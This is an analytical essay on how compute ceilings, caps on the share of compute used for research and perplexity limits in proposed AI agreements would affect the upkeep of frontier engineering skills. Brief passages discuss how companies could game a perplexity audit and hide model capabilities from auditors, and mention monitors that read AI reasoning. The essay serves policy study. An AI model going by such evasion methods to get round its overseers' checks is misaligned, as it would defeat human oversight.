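# How the height of a training-compute limit affects the upkeep of frontier AI engineering skills

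## Training compute, thresholds and the skills at stake

Developers train an AI model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well or completes tasks. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, called training compute, which is done on specialised chips. Training compute is one of the few things about a model that an outsider can estimate and an inspector might be able to check. Several groups have therefore proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute.

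Such a limit would also change AI engineers' daily work. The leading companies employ people who can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one calculation for months, and who learned much of this on the job. A high limit would leave most of that work legal, but a low one would end it. The engineers might then lose their skills, or smaller training runs might be enough to maintain them. Governments have reason to care which happens, because engineers in good practice could help a country break the agreement quickly, and could also help restart large-scale work if the parties lifted the limit. No known study measures how well engineers keep their skills under a compute limit, so most conclusions have to be inferred from how training works at different sizes and from other fields where a limit did apply, such as nuclear testing.

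### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. The number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computation it used. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can compute. Proposed agreements use both measures.

For language models, engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

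training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

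The rule covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, the training that follows, must be counted separately, especially when it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from scores. Until about September 2024, leaving it out hardly mattered, because most language models used around 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing. Post-training compute has grown very fast since then.

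The usual figures also leave out experiments. Epoch AI's training-compute figure for a model covers only the final run that produced it, and the trial runs before it can cost far more. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including trials and final runs, and guesses that training GPT-4.5 cost a little under $500 million. If that ratio is at all typical, engineers get most of their practice in runs other than a flagship model's final run, and most of those are presumably much smaller. A compute limit applies to each run separately, so it could forbid the final run but still allow much of the experimental work.

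### From FLOP to chips and days

The time a training run takes to reach a given FLOP total depends on the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, and utilization, the share of that peak speed that becomes useful computation.

run time = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization)

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP occupies 100,000 H100s for 289 days, or 200,000 for 145 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP occupies 10,000 chips for 29 days, and a run of 10^19 FLOP occupies a single chip for seven hours.

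These results fit outside estimates. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 40,000 H100s for 90 days to 100,000 for 165 days. Under the formula, that is about 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a nearly fivefold range even though this is one of the better-documented large runs.

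A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and the 10^15 figure is for 16-bit numbers. With coarser 8-bit numbers, the same chip is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second, nearly twice as fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the 8-bit rating to express other chips as "H100-equivalents". A developer who trains in 8-bit could therefore finish the same FLOP total in about half the time. An agreement that limited speed would have to specify the number format.

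Developers who are short of chips cannot simply train for longer. Epoch AI calculates that hardware and methods improve so fast that a run longer than about nine months would give better results if it started later (its central estimate is 8.6 months). Within nine months, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 107,000 H100s, while one of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 1,100. Very large runs therefore force engineers to work with very large clusters. A low compute limit removes that need, even if the large clusters still exist.

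### How large frontier runs are now

A frontier run is a training run about as large as the largest under way at the time. The largest run known to Epoch AI trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A higher figure circulates in American politics. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP as about 100 times below leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That would put those models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, but there is little evidence for this figure. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall chip supply. Forecasting AI Futures'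 *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes his guess and adds that it would be roughly on the long-run trend. In 2025, however, You told Transformer not to expect a 10^27 FLOP pretraining run before 2027.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relayed a clarification on LessWrong that this count includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He uses a working estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has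 postponed until January 2027.

So the link between having the largest training run and having the best model has weakened somewhat. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks it could weaken further. According to 机器之心's summary of his argument, better algorithms now drive so much of the progress that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need vast computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The weaker link also makes a common way of guessing at undisclosed runs less reliable. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it picked out candidates partly by benchmark scores, and a good score is now weaker evidence of a large run.

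The best-supported figure for the largest training runs is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 10^27 is a plausible upper figure. This twofold difference matters little compared with limits that are tens or thousands of times lower.

### Triggers and ceilings

A trigger is a threshold above which a run or a model is still permitted but brings legal duties. A ceiling is a limit above which the run is forbidden. Both are written as a power of ten followed by "FLOP", and people often confuse them in public debate.

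The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds in current law trigger duties for developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models whose developers take on safety duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and also imposes duties. None of these laws stops a company from training a model with ten times the threshold compute. Sacks's quarrel was also over a trigger. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the American threshold to be lowered to 10^25. A trigger may lead some developers to stay below it to save on compliance costs, but engineers at a large laboratory can keep practising on models of any size.

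Ceilings on training compute are found only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and their enforcement, and finds that four name a compute threshold. These are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025); *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025); *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI; and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025).

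| Proposal | Ceiling on one run (FLOP) | Ceiling on speed (FLOP/s) | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | none given | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |

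In the top two rows, the speed limit also restricts how much compute a training run can use. A peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s is that of 10,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in nine months. The practical ceiling in the plan of Miotti and colleagues is therefore nearer 10^26 than 10^27 FLOP, unless a developer could lawfully combine several clusters. Aguirre's limit allows ten times the speed, which yields about 9 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period, close to his limit on total compute.

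The threshold might also fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that dangerous capabilities require, so the parties to an agreement would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover those capabilities. Engineers who had enough permitted work to stay in practice in the first year could find much of it forbidden by the fifth.

### Four kinds of skill

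"Frontier engineering" covers several jobs, and a compute ceiling would affect some more than others. The useful test is whether a skill is scale-dependent, meaning it deals with problems that appear or become serious only with very many chips, very large models or very long runs.

Of the skills at stake, running large clusters seems the most likely to depend on scale. Suppose each chip, with its share of cables and power supplies, fails once every five years on average (an invented figure, though real clusters do fail often). A cluster of 100 chips would then have a failure about every 18 days, and one of 100,000 chips about every 26 minutes. Someone can restart the job by hand on the small cluster, but the large one needs automatic failure detection, spare machines and frequent saved copies of the model, or the run will make little progress.

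A limit on training compute would still leave companies free to build large data centres. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and much of the world's capacity serves users rather than training models. Engineers who keep those services running would still deal with broken chips, cooling and power. They would get less practice at keeping all the chips synchronised, because a fault in one machine serving users need not stall the rest. A company could also use 100,000 H100s for a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP, but the run would finish in seven hours. Engineers could practise starting a run at that scale, but not keeping one going for months.

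The need to split a model across chips depends more on the size of the model than on the size of the training run. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model must be split across at least 81 of them. The chips constantly pass results to each other, and engineers have to divide the model so that they spend little time waiting. A model with one billion parameters fits on a single chip, so training one gives engineers no practice in this skill.

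Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so engineers could still train a large model under a low ceiling by using fewer tokens. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they could train a 405-billion-parameter model on about 410 billion tokens, whereas Meta used 15.6 trillion for its model of that size. The model would perform poorly for its size, but engineers would get real practice in splitting it across chips. They would have less commercial reason to practise spreading a single run over several distant data centres. Transformer reported in 2025 that most companies would have had to do this to reach 10^27 FLOP, with some loss of efficiency, but nobody needs to do it for a run that fits in one data centre.

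Keeping training numerically stable means preventing small errors from growing until the model stops learning or suddenly gets worse. Chips round every number they store, and the faster 8-bit formats round more coarsely. Errors can build up more in larger models and longer runs, and a fault that appears after two months wastes far more training than one that appears after two hours. But engineers can cause some instabilities in small models, for example by raising the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. How much of the skill engineers can keep under a compute limit depends on how many large-run failures have small-run versions, and there is no complete list of either.

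Choosing and testing algorithms seems to be the skill that needs scale least. Researchers can try ideas in small runs and extrapolate because of scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes these as a predictable fall in a model's prediction error as parameters, data and compute grow, which forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Companies rely on such tests before they commit to an expensive run. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested to *Transformer* that xAI had tried to rely on sheer compute with Grok 4, which was not clearly better than rivals trained with less. If he is right, algorithmic skill matters more than practice with large runs, and a compute limit would leave much of that skill intact.

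Some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A team confined to small runs could measure only the 1.1-fold gain and drop the idea. Scaling laws for pretraining also leave out reinforcement learning, which does not affect the error they predict (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Methods that work on smaller models can also be hard to apply to larger ones. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 partly because its new post-training techniques were not yet ready for a model that large, and getting them ready would have taken more experiments than it had time or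 chips for. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside OpenAI, but if it is right, even a very well-funded team needed practice at the larger size.

### Measuring the share of practice

Three measures help to compare ceilings, and they can disagree.

The gap is the ratio between a frontier run and the largest permitted run, counted in factors of ten. Because an agreement would itself stop larger runs, it makes sense to use the frontier as it stood beforehand. If that frontier is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the gap is 0.7 for a limit of 10^26, 1.7 for 10^25 and 2.7 for 10^24. Taking 10^27 as the frontier adds 0.3 to each. The gap is easy to compute, but it treats every factor of ten as equally hard to cross. This is probably wrong, because going from one chip to ten is unlikely to teach engineers as much as going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

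Another measure is the fraction of recent runs that would still be legal. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is five to ten times lower than the compute used in the largest runs, yet Anthropic's disclosure indicates that most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been lawful under it. The measure's weakness is that it depends on which runs are counted. Epoch AI's tally of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 11 in 2020 to 81 in 2024, but such lists include only notable, publicly announced models. Epoch AI warns that, for a threshold as low as 10^23, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections. The lists also omit companies' internal experiments, and counting those would raise the legal fraction, perhaps by a lot.

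The measure closest to skill is the share of known engineering problems that engineers would still encounter under the limit. Estimating it means listing the problems that teams have reported from large training runs and judging which would also occur in runs below the limit. The result depends on how finely one divides the list and on what companies choose to publish, and a simple count gives a nuisance the same weight as a fault that can ruin a run. However, the measure does identify specific things people might forget how to do.

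Breakout time is the time a party would need to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. It includes the training run and the preparation for it, such as gathering chips and relearning skills that engineers could not lawfully practise.

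## Limits that leave frontier-size runs legal

Some proposals would slow AI development without forbidding a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run. Engineers could still lose practice, because companies might train large models less often, on smaller clusters or for less time. Different proposals restrict the total compute behind a model, the share of a company's chips used for research, or how accurately a model predicts text.

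### What counts towards 10^27 FLOP

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to set a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. He explains in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, that this was more compute than any existing AI system had used, and that regulators could adjust the figure later. The ceiling is still about twice the figure for Grok 4, but developers would reach it in about five months if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year. Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's postponed model, 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, is already above the ceiling. Engineers could keep doing runs of today's size while the agreement lasted, but they could not learn to do larger ones.

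Under the definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre counts every computation whose result could have changed what the model produces, from preparing the data to fine-tuning. If a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), the larger model's training counts as well. Suppose a company trains a "teacher" with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a "student" with 5 × 10^26. Each run alone would be legal, but the student's total would be 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, over the ceiling.

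Read literally, the definition also covers software that AI systems write. If a coding agent wrote part of the training program, different code could have led to a different model, so the compute that trained the agent counts too. Aguirre stops the count only where a person has significantly changed the material. A company that leaves its engineering to AI agents would therefore reach the limit sooner than one whose engineers rework the code. This is probably unintended, but it would give companies a reason to keep their engineers in practice.

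Under Aguirre's exemption, if a developer trains several models and people decide to discard all but one, the compute used on the discarded models does not count towards the total for the one that is kept. A company could therefore run as many experiments as it could afford, each using up to 10^27 FLOP. It is less clear what would happen if an AI system chose which models to discard, since the exemption refers to human judgment.

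Other parts of the proposal might reduce practice more than the ceiling does. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training any model that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality and OpenAI's o3 as an example of strong intelligence. Today's best models have both strengths and can carry out long tasks alone, so most frontier runs would probably need this approval.

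Developers of such models would also be liable for any harm the models caused, even without fault. Aguirre hopes this will persuade companies not to build the models until they can make them trustworthy and controllable. One way to avoid this strict liability is to stay below a compute threshold, which he would set at least ten times lower than the ceiling, at 10^26 FLOP or less. Companies might therefore all be unwilling to risk a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it were legal.

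### Limits on speed

Aguirre pairs his ceiling with a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path*, have the same ceiling with a limit of 10^19. Dividing the ceiling by the speed gives the shortest time in which a cluster working at that speed could complete the largest permitted run:

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

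At 40% utilization the times are two and a half times as long.

| Peak speed of the cluster | Number of H100s | Time for 10^27 FLOP at full speed | Time at 40% utilization | Largest nine-month run at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 116 days | 289 days | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |

However, Aguirre's speed limit applies to inference, the running of a finished model, and not to training. He measures it as the compute that goes into each new output divided by the time between outputs. The 116 days would matter only if regulators applied the same number to training clusters. Aguirre does relate speed to total training compute in his reporting thresholds, which are a hundred times lower, at 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s. He notes that a cluster of that speed would take several months to perform that much training.

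Under Aguirre's plan as written, a company could train on a cluster of any size. With 500,000 H100s at 40% utilization, it would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. A tightly connected cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data on how the chips are working. This would burden the operator but wouldn't change the engineering work, so engineers could keep all the skills needed for very large clusters, including clusters larger than any in use today.

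The inference limit might reduce practice at running models for users. Aguirre suggests that a network producing outputs steadily has an inference rate roughly equal to the speed of the whole cluster running it, which would limit one model to about 100,000 H100s. But his formal definition applies to a series of outputs, and thousands of copies answering different people might count as thousands of separate series. It is also unclear how to count the copies in reinforcement learning, where many copies of a model attempt tasks at once. If they count together, the rule would limit cluster size for reinforcement learning but not for pretraining.

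The speed limit of Miotti and colleagues would be far more restrictive if it covered training clusters. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-4.5 is 40,000 H100s, four times as many as 10^19 FLOP/s would allow. Under the speed limit, reaching the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would take almost eight years, which no developer would spend on one model. Raising the ceiling tenfold would therefore not change the engineers' work, but raising the speed limit tenfold would allow clusters of 100,000 chips again.

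Much of the skill of running clusters would survive at 10,000 chips. At the failure rate in the earlier invented example, a cluster of that size has a failure about every four and a half hours, so engineers would still have to maintain its automatic recovery systems. They would lose practice with failures that come every half hour, and they would have little reason to spread a run over several data centres. My guess is that recovering those skills would take less time than learning them from nothing, but no direct evidence settles this.

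A fixed speed limit would also permit fewer chips as hardware improved. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. By the same conversion, a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would allow about 10,000 H100s or 1,000 B200s. Part of any such difference can come from the number format used to measure each chip's speed. Either way, under an unchanged limit, engineers might start with a cluster of 10,000 chips and have only 1,000 some years later.

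The plans also differ over who would do the work. According to Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* would send all frontier AI development through a single international body. That body's staff could maintain their frontier skills while engineers at private companies worked on smaller runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list both plans among those that require licences for developers and an authority's advance approval for training, so neither would leave frontier runs open to every company. A few hundred experts in one institution might be enough to preserve the knowledge. Whether a particular country could use that knowledge to break out of the agreement would depend on where those experts went.

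### A cap on the share of compute for research

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable, with no limit on the size of a run. Under this proposal, described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies would use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research. In a blog version of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.

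The cap requires a way to measure how a company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen would have each company log every job, with the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. The company would then convert the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and classify the jobs using both AI and human reviewers.

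A job counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. Experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data and training better models all count, as does the company's internal use of AI for any of these purposes. The company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not counted as capabilities work. An independent auditor would check the result.

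Dean and Larsen give an example disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64% of compute. Another 2% goes to serving customers in ways that feed back into training, for a total of 66%. In a slower version, that total falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. These percentages are illustrative and aren't evidence about any real company.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company under strong pressure to hide its research. Such a company might use outside computing power that the log does not cover, or label capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen argue that tougher audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might be using 21%, which would give its engineers 40% more practice than the cap was meant to allow.

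The cap reduces the total compute available for research without limiting the size of any single run. Under a 15% cap, a hypothetical company with a million H100-equivalents could use an average of 150,000 for capabilities work. At 40% utilization, those chips could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days if the company did no other capabilities work in that time. Engineers could still practise at full frontier scale, but each large run would use a much bigger share of the compute budget.

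The largest usable cluster would depend on the period over which regulators averaged the share. If the cap applied to each two-week report, the company could use all million chips for one capabilities job for only about two days. If it applied to the yearly average, the company could use them all for one run of 55 days and perform 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. A yearly average would allow a larger run than Aguirre's ceiling does, even though the cap on research sounds much stricter.

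### Experiments or final runs

A company under the cap would have to choose between its experiments and its largest final run. There is little public evidence on how laboratories divide their compute. The most useful figures still come from Epoch AI, which estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. That estimate was made from outside the company and covers one company in one year, and the split may have changed a great deal with the growth of reinforcement learning.

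If capabilities work takes Dean and Larsen's illustrative 66% of a company's total compute, and the flagship takes a tenth of that, the flagship uses roughly 6.6% of the total and other capabilities work uses 59.4%. Under a 15% cap on capabilities work, the company could keep the flagship at its old size, but only 8.4% would remain for other capabilities work, about a seventh of what it had before. If the company instead cut everything in proportion, the flagship would shrink by a factor of 4.4, for example from 5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

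Keeping the flagship training run at full size would protect the skills of people who run large clusters but weaken those of people who develop algorithms. Cutting the flagship and the experiments in proportion would protect more of the experiments. A company could also train a flagship half as often, so its engineers would still get experience with very large runs, but less frequently. If Epoch AI is right about why OpenAI built GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, companies may put experiments first when chips are scarce.

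Companies could not easily avoid this by doing training runs just to keep engineers in practice. Dean and Larsen's category covers anything that improves capabilities, which would probably include a drill that made a team better at training large models. However, the engineers who keep services running for customers would have more work than before.

The loss might also be temporary, because the cap is a percentage of a company's total compute. If that total doubled every seven months, as the capacity of the largest AI data centre has done, 15% of it would equal 66% of the original total after about 15 months. Engineers at the company and its competitors would then have as much research computing as before the cap, so the cap would have delayed progress without reducing their practice for long.

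A company could also end the slowdown quickly by moving its chips back to research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect such a move to cause a spike in progress. The chips would already be in place, and engineers who had kept doing some frontier runs would know how to use them. This readiness is an advantage for anyone who wants to preserve the option of restarting large-scale work.

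### A limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits that depend on how well a model predicts text. The measure is perplexity, which is high when a model predicts badly. Researchers give the model a text it has not seen in training and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

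log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Its log-perplexity is about 0.69. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss, that scaling laws predict.

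In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements for the company's models and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects important new abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI staff added that they were not yet making a specific proposal, so there is no agreed number to analyse.

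Models might reach a limit of this kind soon. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would cross Pachocki's whole window in under seven weeks at the newer pace, compared with about 11 months at the older one. However, the newer trend covers less than a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

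### What practice a perplexity limit would leave

A perplexity limit restricts the result of pretraining but not the amount of compute. Loss falls as a run proceeds, so engineers could start a run on any number of chips and stop when the model reached the limit. If developers set the limit at the level of today's best models, runs of today's size would remain legal.

A perplexity limit might gradually remove the need for very large pretraining runs without forbidding them, because better algorithms reach the same loss with less compute. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models followed the same rate, a run that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the limit today would need 2 × 10^26 after one year and about 1.3 × 10^25 after four. The rate for language models could well be different, but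 the compute needed would still fall.

Companies would have one commercial reason to keep some runs large. Within limits, a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text. This takes more training compute, but the finished model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users might save money overall. Engineers would then still practice using large clusters and managing long runs, though they would get less practice at splitting very large models across chips.

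Post-training, a large part of frontier AI engineering, would remain unrestricted. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in perplexity. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

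In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. He collected 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. With perplexity held constant, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

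If the result carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would carry over. Developers built these models without a perplexity cap, and a real cap would push companies to put more money and talent into post-training, so his figure may understate how much progress would continue. But post-training might have diminishing returns if the underlying models stopped improving.

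Engineers would probably get less practice in pretraining and more in reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki, finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's position, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Large-scale reinforcement learning still needs big clusters, but it would only partly replace pretraining practice, because much of the work is generating separate attempts at tasks, which do not all have to be synchronised.

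### Objections to a perplexity limit

On 2 December 2026, Larsen and colleagues assessed a simple version of the idea, in which developers agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would help somewhat, but less than other ways of slowing AI development. Their objections are relevant to what engineers could keep doing under such an agreement.

Larsen and colleagues worry that developers could cheat the perplexity measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token would make the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would notice a trick this crude, but there may be subtler ones. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring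 out abilities the company has hidden. Even honest changes could cause disputes, for example if a company trained its models to predict several tokens at once. A company that hid its models' real quality could continue frontier pretraining as before, so its engineers would lose no practice.

Another difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. This seems fixable, since OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not hard and Ivanov made one in his own study. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily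 create a shared test for all the companies.

Their more serious objection is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large pretraining runs, building up an "overhang" of unused progress. If someone stole the algorithms or a company left the agreement, capabilities could rise very quickly to near the level they would have reached without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay could be worthwhile, and point out that developers might lift the limit gradually or never.

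The overhang might be harder to use than they suppose. Some algorithms behave differently at large scale, as in Davidson's example of mixture-of-experts models, so a company that had tested its new methods only in small or shortened runs would not know which of them would work at full scale. Its engineers might need several expensive attempts to find out. But they would start with much of the necessary experience, because they would have kept running post-training and other permitted work on their large clusters.

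Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone might turn today's pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human, which could then design stronger systems despite the limit. They would like the proposal much better if it also restricted progress in pretraining algorithms. Such a restriction would reach the researchers who test new methods in small runs, whom a compute ceiling affects least.

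## The 10^26 FLOP line in US law, read as a ceiling

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is above the largest known training run. A ceiling of 10^26 would be below that run, so some engineers could no longer do work they have done before. None of the four proposals that name a ceiling uses 10^26, but legislators who wanted a ceiling might well start from it because it is the best-known threshold in American AI law, where exceeding it triggers duties but is not forbidden.

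### From an executive order to two state laws

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. For any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria.

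Companies also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that peak takes 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers or about 50,000 using 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify a format.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as defunct. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules, had already used the 10^26 FLOP threshold to identify "controlled models". California later included it in SB 53, and New York in the RAISE Act.

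| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | since January 2026 | from January 2027 |
| What counts towards 10^26 | operations used to train the model | original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | report to the federal government | publish safety information | publish safety information and register |
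| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | none in section 4.2 | 15 days | 72 hours |
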